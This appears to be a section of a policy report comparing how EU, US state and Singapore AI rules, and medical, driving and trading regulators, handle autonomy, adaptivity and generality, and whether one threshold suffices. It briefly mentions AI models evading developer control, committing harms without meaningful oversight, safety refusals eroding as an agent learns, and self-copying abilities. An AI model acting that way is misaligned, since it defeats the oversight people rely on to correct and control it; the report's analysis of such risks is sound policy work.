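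CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change to an AI system is a substantial modification. In its example, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess existing employees for promotion. The retailer also adds attendance records and a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes would probably count as a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining would count if the retailer only retrained the system on the past year's applications and its accuracy shifted between demographic groups.

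The answer depends partly on what the provider planned. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider that plans only for "regular retraining" has set hardly any limit. If it instead promises that accuracy will not fall by more than two percentage points for any group, an inspector can check this. The Act sets no such limit, so a lot depends on how strictly assessors read the plans.

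A system's behaviour can also change because another system has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one program's risk scores determine how readily another warns staff that a patient is getting worse. An approved update to the first program improves its scores for elderly patients, but the warning program now receives scores outside the range its testers checked. It may perform worse even though nobody has modified it.

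Agents pose a different problem for rules based on use. A company might give its staff a general assistant that can plan and use other software. If a manager asks it to fill a vacancy, it might rank the applicants itself, even though nobody installed it as a hiring system. Under the current rule, someone who gives a system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. CERRE thinks this rule is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own actions.

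### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment did not change the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model, the compute presumption, Annex XIII or the rule on planned changes. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

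The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly changed the timetable. The high-risk rules, including those for learning systems, now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes how older systems may avoid these rules. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type until it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't settle whether learning counts as a design change. A hiring tool released in November 2027 might therefore keep learning for years without becoming subject to the high-risk rules.

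The Omnibus also added codes for the technologies that independent assessors are qualified to check. There are separate codes for systems that "learn from their environment", for generative AI (including systems built on general-purpose models) and for emerging technologies such as agentic AI. These codes are categories of expertise and set no safety levels, although together they appear to cover all three properties. The learning code comes under a heading that excludes generative and general-purpose systems. A general chatbot that learns from its users would therefore be classified as generative AI, and its assessor might not be qualified to check learning systems.

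### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a safety framework.

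Autonomy appears in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
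- evading the control of its developer or user

The law therefore treats autonomy as part of how a disaster might happen, not as a property that triggers duties once it reaches some level. This focuses the law on serious harm rather than on harmless agents. But it would miss an accident like Knight's, even if a frontier model caused it, because Knight's loss was under $1 billion and bad trades are not theft. People will also argue about the word "meaningful" if an employee approved the agent's actions without reading them.

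SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide what is substantial, so the state has no common measure of how much a model has changed. A model that stores notes about its users might never count as a new version, in which case this rule would not require a new report.

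New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses similar ideas. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Its definition of critical harm included serious crimes that a model committed with "no meaningful human intervention". It also required developers to report autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the behaviour showed an increased risk of critical harm. This reporting rule comes closer to regulating autonomy, because it could apply before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

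### Federal control over releases

The US government also began to intervene in individual releases in 2026. A June executive order proposed a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell how much weight officials give to autonomy, adaptivity or generality.

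### Singapore's rules for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that companies first consider what an agent may do in a particular job, including its autonomy, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions. It then recommends restricting the agent's tools and permissions and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible payment.

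This would suit the online shop, whose small refund model falls far below any compute threshold. A shop that followed the framework might cap each day's refunds and send unusual ones to an employee. The framework also recommends checking that human oversight still works, because people may come to trust an agent too much and approve its actions automatically.

The framework is voluntary and sets no numerical limit. This flexibility makes sense because the safe level of autonomy varies so much between jobs, but two companies could follow the framework in good faith and give the same agent very different powers.

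### The laws side by side

In this table, a definition helps determine what a law covers, a criterion is a factor that companies or officials must consider, and a threshold is a stated level that triggers duties.

| Law or guidance | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI systems | Definition, with no stated level | Definition, but optional | None |
| EU: general-purpose models | None | None | Definition; 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a non-binding sign |
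| EU: systemic risk | Criterion | Criterion, meaning the ability to learn new tasks | Definition and criterion; the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| EU: high-risk systems | Criterion for the amount of oversight | Criterion: whether the provider planned the change | Criterion in an exemption for narrow tasks |
| EU: Code of Practice | Criterion | Criterion; material changes require an update | None directly |
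| California: SB 53 | Definition of catastrophic risk | Criterion: "substantially modified" versions | Definition; the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| New York: RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Definition of critical harm and of safety incidents | None directly | None directly; the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations plus cost |
| Singapore: agent framework | Criterion | Criterion, through continued monitoring | None |

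### Who is responsible when a model keeps changing?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning would strain rules that treat a model as a finished product. At the time of writing, in December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use, so the argument is partly a forecast, although memory features already raise some of the same problems.

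If a model could gain abilities after its developer had finished counting training compute, that count would become a worse guide to the model's capability. Audits before release would also be less useful. For example, a pharmaceutical company might use a model for ordinary research and unintentionally teach it skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. If every user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend suggests that this could end regulation based on models.

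That may be too pessimistic if the developer hosts all the copies. A law could still require the developer to restrict what the copies learn, test a sample of them and restore earlier versions. These measures would be much harder to enforce if people ran the models on their own computers, and Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that the outcome depends partly on where the learning takes place.

Some scholars would regulate a developer's overall practices instead of its individual models. This avoids having to decide when one model becomes another. But Wilf-Townsend notes that this approach could miss changes that users cause after the developer has finished its work.

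Learning also makes it harder to decide who should be liable. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company retrains it for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent who uses the product unintentionally teaches it over time to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may know little about AI. The developer understands the model best but no longer controls what it learns. The software company is in between, and it may know the most about the risks in insurance.

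Wilf-Townsend doesn't choose among them. One reasonable approach would be to give most of the responsibility to whoever decided to let the product learn and could have limited or monitored its learning, which in this case is probably the software company. A user who deliberately trained the model to break the law would be easier to blame, but might be hard to find or unable to pay. Closer monitoring of each copy would help show who caused a change, but would also expose what people did with their private assistants.

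Under the EU's high-risk rules, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Omnibus requires the original provider to supply information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This arrangement works reasonably well for a software company that retrains a model on purpose, but poorly for an insurance agent who has only used the product as intended.

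The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products sold after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that appear after sale if they still control the product, for instance through updates. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so clients who lost insurance because of their race would have to rely on discrimination law.

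## How have medicine, transport and finance regulated these properties?

Some industries already have rules aimed at one property at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device in advance, which limits adaptivity. Driverless-car regulators decide separately whether a car needs a person on board and where it may go. Financial regulators require automatic limits on trading programs, even very simple programs. Regulators of general-purpose AI could borrow from all three, but the existing rules work largely because someone has defined the task and can measure a failure.

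### Medicine: approving changes in advance

The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A maker that wants to change a device significantly usually has to apply again. That is slow for software that could improve with each new batch of patient data, so in 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan listing future changes with its application, and if the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

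The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set beforehand.
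3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

If a change is not listed in the plan, or fails its test, the maker will probably need a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. A plan also can't allow changes to what the device is for, so it controls adaptivity partly by keeping generality fixed.

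Fibresolve, a program made by the Californian company Imvaria, has such a plan. It reports whether a CT scan of the lungs suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from some 200 others. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared the plan, which permits three changes: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. The test method is to compare each new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards from the original clearance. The impact assessment lists loss of accuracy as the main risk and checking the new version on test data as the remedy. The assessment's public summary is almost the same for all three changes, so it adds little to the test method.

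Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, report on an update made under the plan. They ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients:

| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

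The first gain is only three extra patients out of 83, which could easily be chance. But the new version didn't have to be better. It only had to avoid being much worse:

lower confidence limit of (new rate − old rate) > −10 percentage points

For the first row the lower limit was −1.2 points, so the update passed. Ten points is a wide margin for a program that catches 41% of cases, because losing ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to catch. Some of the researchers also work for Imvaria. If the company tested every future version on the same 300 patients, it could end up choosing versions that just happened to do well on those patients.

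Each new version could be slightly worse than the last and still pass this kind of comparison. Imvaria's protocol limits the total decline by also requiring each version to meet the fixed targets set for the original. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tried a similar safeguard on a program that predicts sepsis. They retrained it on data they deliberately mixed with another hospital's, and the share of cases it caught fell from 72.3% to 70.2%. That was still above the 66% minimum, but the drop exceeded the permitted 1.5 points from a fixed reference, so the safeguard sent the update for clinical review.

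### Few plans and little continuous learning

The FDA's guidance allows plans to cover changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", and suggests setting boundaries on those changes. Few devices, if any, learn this way, and Afdideh and colleagues describe AI devices on the market as "generally locked" after authorisation. The plans have therefore mostly governed occasional updates by engineers, which are easier to control than the changes a system like Tay makes as it learns from strangers.

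Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 more in radiology in 2025. Those two counts total 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so the studies must have counted differently. Inconsistent FDA records may partly explain the difference, since the agency's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

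The same radiology review found that no public summary described continuous monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. Outsiders can therefore see which changes a maker is allowed to make, but not how far performance must decline before the maker has to act.

It is unclear whether the plans make patients safer. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3% of cleared radiology tools have a registered trial, so there is little evidence about patient outcomes even for the original versions. The FDA's database of adverse events doesn't help much either. Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so a device could slowly get worse without appearing in the database.

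### Transport: how much alone, and where

Car regulators have had to deal with autonomy and something close to generality at the same time. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades autonomy from 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In outline:

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
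| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings | The person | Not applicable |
| 1 | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person | Limited |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the person supervises | The person | Limited |
| 3 | The system | The person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5 | The system | The system | Any that a human driver could manage |

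The last column refers to the operational design domain. SAE defines this as the specific conditions in which a system is designed to work, as quoted in ACT Research's *What Is Operational Design Domain*. These might include certain districts, speeds, times of day and weather. A shuttle that follows one road around a campus and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4 but have different domains.

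The two scales partly overlap. The step from level 3 to level 4 removes the person who takes over, which is a change in autonomy. But the step from level 4 to level 5 removes the limit on conditions, as the older wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* also shows, so the top of the autonomy scale partly measures breadth. This is a narrow kind of breadth, since a car that handles fog as well as sunshine is still doing the same task.

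Waymo's robotaxi service in California shows how a regulator can expand a vehicle's permitted autonomy and operating area separately. In early 2022 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo charge for rides in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo County with a safety driver in the car. In August 2023 it let the company charge for rides in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, which was mainly a change in autonomy. In March 2024 it approved service in Los Angeles and on more of the San Francisco Peninsula, which changed only where the cars could go.

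The cars counted as level 4 throughout, because SAE's levels describe what a feature is designed to do. The safety driver was a condition of the permit. Waymo's regulators therefore separated ability from permission, as ExxonMobil does for its agents, and changed the permission as evidence accumulated.

Regulators can also withdraw one permission while leaving others in place. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it keep testing with a safety driver.

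These rules limited how many people were exposed to driverless cars while regulators learned about them. Their effect on the number of crashes is harder to estimate because the cars were improving over the same period. The automation levels don't measure how well a car drives, so a regulator that relied on the level alone could approve a fully autonomous but dangerous car.

### Finance: limits on what a program can do alone

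In the US, traders generally reach a stock exchange through a broker, and the SEC makes the broker responsible for stopping bad orders. When it proposed the rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC argued that malfunctions and mistakes are a risk whether a broker is trading for itself or for a customer, so it designed the rule to cover all market access. Brokers must apply these controls to a ten-line program just as they would to a sophisticated learning system.

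The main control is a check that software makes before each order leaves the broker. A simple version is:

money already committed + value of the new order ≤ limit

If the limit is $2 million and $1.95 million is already committed, the software would reject an order for $100,000. The broker must also have controls against orders that look like errors, including duplicates. According to the SEC, the final rule puts these safeguards under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control, so a customer can't switch them off.

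The EU has similar limits in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. Firms that give clients direct access to a trading venue must stop those clients from exceeding pre-set trading and credit thresholds, as Markets Media's *Market Access Rule the Critical Test for Compliance* describes. The law defines algorithmic trading partly by "limited or no human intervention", so whether it covers a program depends partly on the program's autonomy.

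The detailed EU standards in Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also require two hard stops. One is a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's outstanding orders. The other is a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

The throttle comes closer than the other rules to a direct threshold on autonomy, because it limits how much a program can do between two human decisions. A limit of 3,000 executions would have stopped Knight Capital's router in about two seconds. A kill switch is slower because someone has to decide to use it. But the EU lets each firm set its own execution limit, so a firm that wants fewer interruptions can choose a high one.

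Not every firm has followed the US rule properly, and it was already in force when Knight failed. In 2022 *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, described firms that had no pre-trade limits for some trading venues or couldn't justify the limits they had set. In 2026 FINRA was still reporting unreasonable limits, as well as firms that left certain types of order out of their error checks. These examples don't show how common such failures are. The rule's successes are also hard to count because the news rarely covers orders that the software blocks.

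Limits on money work well against a sudden runaway loss but not against every harm a trading program could cause. Programs that learned to keep prices high, as the simulated sellers did, could stay below their limits every day. A firm that also wanted to control adaptivity would need another test.

### How far the analogy goes

Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question, and surgical tissue samples from 94.7% of its test patients helped establish the right answer. Trading losses can be measured, and vehicle crashes are usually obvious. A general-purpose model is harder to assess because it gets requests its developer never imagined, and experts may disagree about whether its answers are good. The developer could still write a plan for how the model will learn, but would have trouble setting the pass marks.

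As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA published a discussion paper on such devices in August. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these devices can accept open-ended requests, do several tasks and give different responses to similar inputs. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* objects that the discussion paper doesn't explain how a maker should set the requirements that any pass marks would depend on. It also points out that a design change normally triggers new testing, but a generative system's performance may drift even when its design hasn't changed.

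The maker may not control the change, because many products are built on a model from another company, which can update it at any time. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the FDA is considering, which range from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation before making it. The FDA's discussion paper also suggests grading devices by how independently they act, from giving information to acting with no supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Adopting both ideas would give the FDA separate rules for autonomy and adaptivity in the same product, but so far it has only asked for comments.

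Approved limits on change could still work for the parts of a general model's behaviour that evaluators can score, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or reveals private data. The developer could set a limit on decline in advance and measure each version against the original release, so that small losses couldn't add up to more than the limit. Cursor's five-hour cycle is far too fast for a regulator to review each version, but automatic tests could keep up if pass marks existed.

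Such limits would not cover behaviour that nobody had thought to test. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a European plan to adopt the FDA's approach. It similarly argues that change plans help only with changes a maker can foresee when it applies, which makers of innovative AI often can't do. This problem is more serious for a chatbot that learns from millions of people than for a program that reads lung scans.

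Declared operating limits work well for an AI agent's tools and permissions. A company can state that an agent may read invoices but not pay them, and software can enforce this whatever the agent tries to do. Widening these permissions one at a time, as California did for Waymo, would make it easier to tell which change caused a problem. Limits on subject matter are harder to enforce. A car can check its location and usually detect heavy rain, but a chatbot may be unable to tell whether a question about toxic chemicals comes from a student or a poisoner.

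Hard stops may be the easiest feature to copy, since they don't require anyone to understand why a system is misbehaving. They work best when every action has to pass through one point, as orders pass through a broker. An agent's payments could pass through a similar check, but a spending limit wouldn't prevent it from giving dangerous advice. Stopping the system must also be safe. The Cruise car did its worst damage while trying to pull over, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors with records split between two systems.

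## Would a single threshold be enough?

One threshold would be easier to write, test and enforce than three, and there is a reasonable case that it would be enough. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a single score might stand in for both generality and the ability to act alone. A single score would be a much worse measure of adaptivity, because two systems that run the same model can differ completely in how much they learn. Thresholds on dangerous capabilities, or on risk itself, avoid some of these problems but have other gaps.

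### How closely test scores move together

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked AI models. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the median correlation was 0.73. It was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

Statisticians can also estimate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, though up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used only benchmarks created since 2023, found about half. Even that is within the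 40–60% range that Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives as typical of human intelligence tests.

A general score also predicts time horizons fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a capability number, *C*, and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, *D*. They chose the numbers that best fitted this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

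Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers then compared *C* with METR's time horizons and found that

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a *C* of 2.65, which predicts a horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes. *C* explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A regulator could therefore get a rough idea of a new model's horizon from ordinary test scores, without running METR's long tasks.

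But much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch AI points out that almost any test would put such distant models in the same order. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary well among children aged 2 to 16 but is little use for comparing a class of ten-year-olds. Regulators mostly have to compare models released within a few months of each other. The ten best models that Ho and colleagues studied were all within about 0.2 units of capability of each other, which by their formula is only a twofold difference in time horizon.

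Krakauer analyzed models from different periods separately and found that, across four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, so the drop could be due to chance. *DEPART* (2026), which tested models in many languages, found that a model's result on a particular reasoning benchmark typically differed by about 12 points from what its overall strength would suggest, while models' overall strengths typically differed from the average by only about 6 points.

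The current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index but were 17 points apart when Epoch's staff graded them on real work.

Epoch AI found a pattern in some of the divergence. After removing the general factor, it found a second, weaker factor that separated skill at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, from skill at vision and very hard mathematics. Several Claude models were at the agent-task end and GPT-5 was at the other. The second factor was only just distinguishable from noise, but it matters because skill at agent tasks is close to the ability to act alone.

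Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or many separate abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve them. A single threshold would be fairly safe in the first case. In the second, a company could train a model heavily for hacking and neglect its other abilities, producing a dangerous model with an unremarkable average score. The second factor is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

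All of this evidence is about what models can do. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a company lets its agent make payments without approval, or whether the agent keeps notes from one week to the next.

### The same model can learn a lot or nothing

The best evidence on adaptivity comes from tests that measure improvement separately from skill. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch. Agents played each game five or ten times, and the researchers measured learning as the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few.

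Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, gaining 25.2 points compared with 23.0 for Opus. The correlation between average score and improvement, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.87 across all eleven models. This appears to support using a single measure, but part of the correlation is automatic because improvement raises a model's average. Among the six highest scorers, the correlation is only about 0.4, although six models are too few for a reliable figure.

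The software around the model made a bigger difference. Kimi K3 improved by 17.1 points when it ran in OpenCode, a coding agent that let it save and reread files. When the software threw away each game before the next began, the same model improved by 0.3 points. Both systems would fall on the same side of any threshold based on Kimi K3's general ability.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured learning by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start every time:

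gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The formula gives the share of the possible improvement that a system achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, when it kept its whole history in view. It also had the highest overall score, ahead of systems that used Claude Opus 4.7, which belongs to Anthropic's more powerful line. When Sonnet used a notepad instead of the full history, its overall score fell from 22.3% to a poor 3.5% on the benchmark's scale, but it still learned a good deal from the work, with a gain of 18.2%.

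These tests show that a regulator who wants to know how much a system changes has to test the system itself, with its memory switched on. They reward useful learning, so they aren't evidence that a fast learner will also lose its safety training.

### When one property raises another

The properties also affect one another directly. Memory can help an agent finish longer tasks, because late steps often depend on earlier ones. *Leto* (2026) tested a memory system on chains of related tasks. In shopping, it raised the agent's results by 1.3 percentage points on the first purchase and 7.3 on the sixth. In a chain of search questions, the gain grew from zero on the first question to about 14 points on the eighth.

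Memory does not always help. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a scratchpad improved none of ten models on long tasks and made six of them worse, apparently because maintaining it took effort away from the work. Two of the six lost only 0.03 on a scale where the best models scored about 0.9, but Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

Breadth can also lengthen the tasks an agent can complete, since a long job usually mixes several kinds of work. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps in a ten-step job, and 50% of the time at the tenth. It will finish the whole job about 46% of the time. If a new skill raises its success rate on the weak step to 99%, it will finish about 90% of the time. An agent that works alone for longer also collects more experience, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that office agents misused stored material more often as it accumulated.

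These links are one reason the properties rise together, so a defender of the single threshold could cite them as support. But they also mean that a score can go out of date when a developer changes something else. If a company measures an agent's time horizon in March and gives it a memory in June, the March figure may be too low. Retesting the general score after every upgrade would fix this, but it would not detect a change in permissions, because letting an agent make payments without approval does not improve its score on any test.

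### Thresholds on dangerous capabilities

Most company frameworks use capability thresholds, which are easier to justify than limits on autonomy or generality because they concern something harmful. No lawn mower would exceed such a threshold, but the drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules might, even though it was low on all three properties. Capability thresholds also let companies and regulators focus their limited testing time on the few skills that could cause a large number of deaths.

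A capability test would not detect drift in a model's willingness to comply, such as the coding agent refusing less often once it had notes to read. This problem is most serious for models already above the threshold, since companies often rely partly on refusals to keep them safe.

Companies could retest the safeguards of every model above the threshold and restrict any model whose refusal rate fell too far. That would work, but it would amount to a threshold on adaptivity for the most dangerous models.

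Unchecked action in an ordinary domain is harder to cover with a single capability threshold. An agent that pays a company's bills without human review needs no dangerous skill to do harm, and a threshold on "competence at bookkeeping" would apply to every office assistant.

Owners can fail to control such agents even when they bear the losses, as Knight Capital did with its router. They have even less reason to intervene when someone else pays, as German drivers seem to have done when petrol stations adopted pricing software.

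A better reply is that these harms are other regulators' responsibility. The SEC already requires automatic limits on trading programs, so a policy about catastrophic AI risk doesn't need to repeat them. This is persuasive where such a regulator exists, but less so for a general assistant that both pays invoices and answers patients' questions, because each regulator sees only part of what it does and some of its work may have no regulator.

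### Thresholds on risk itself

In principle, a risk threshold could replace all the others, because each property matters only if it makes harm more likely or more severe. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, and one in 100,000 is an error that would do serious damage unless someone caught it. Then

expected failures = actions × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches

If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the agent will cause about one serious failure a year. Without reviewers it will cause about ten, or about 30 if drift also triples the error rate. Autonomy and adaptivity both affect the same total, and generality would add more kinds of error to count. A regulator could allow two failures a year and let the company choose between more reviewers and less learning.

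Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this approach. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let companies spend consistently on different dangers. Setting the limit beforehand would make it harder for a company to measure its model's risk and then decide that this level was acceptable. Companies could also adopt better safety measures as they appeared, without waiting for the rules to change.

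Their paper includes a precedent for merging thresholds. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. This simplified the rule more than the work, because calculating the combined risk still requires a usable estimate for each hazard.

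AI lacks such estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few incidents, that it is poorly understood why models fail, and that companies know their models while governments know more about potential attackers. Companies also have an incentive to underestimate the risk. In the example above, changing the estimated error rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million would cut the expected failures from ten to one, and an outsider would have trouble proving which figure was right. Regulators could require external assessors, or have different people estimate each step towards a disaster so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

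People would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues reviewed, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

For these reasons, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It would next estimate the level of ability at which the risk became too high without further safeguards, and use that estimate, along with expert judgement, to set the capability threshold. Developers would then test for the ability, which they can measure more reliably than the chance of an attack.

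Koessler and colleagues would still use risk estimates directly in some cases, in case the capability thresholds were badly set or out of date. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to inform its board or regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop a release.

The same method could produce a limit on autonomy, although their paper does not propose one. If the agent in the example may cause at most two failures a year, people must catch at least 80% of its errors. Once drift has tripled the error rate, they must catch at least 93%. A risk threshold can therefore be used alongside separate limits, and could help decide how strict each should be.

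### What experts wanted

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| Different thresholds should use different metrics | 1.13 |
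| There should be different risk thresholds for different harms | 1.22 |
| Companies should check systems against thresholds at regular intervals | 1.41 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | 0.54 |

The experts clearly preferred several thresholds to one, but they did not necessarily want one for each property. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 14 mentioned how and how widely companies deploy a system, and 11 mentioned autonomy. Some of those 11 meant dangerous abilities such as self-copying, not ordinary agents with too much freedom. The metrics that Schuett and colleagues report from the consultation include neither adaptivity nor generality. Regular checks, which also had support, would help to control adaptivity whether or not it had its own threshold.

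The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have attracted or encouraged people who favoured them. It also predates most of the agents now in use. The last row combines experts from private companies, who were roughly neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), with the other experts, who mildly supported it (0.70).

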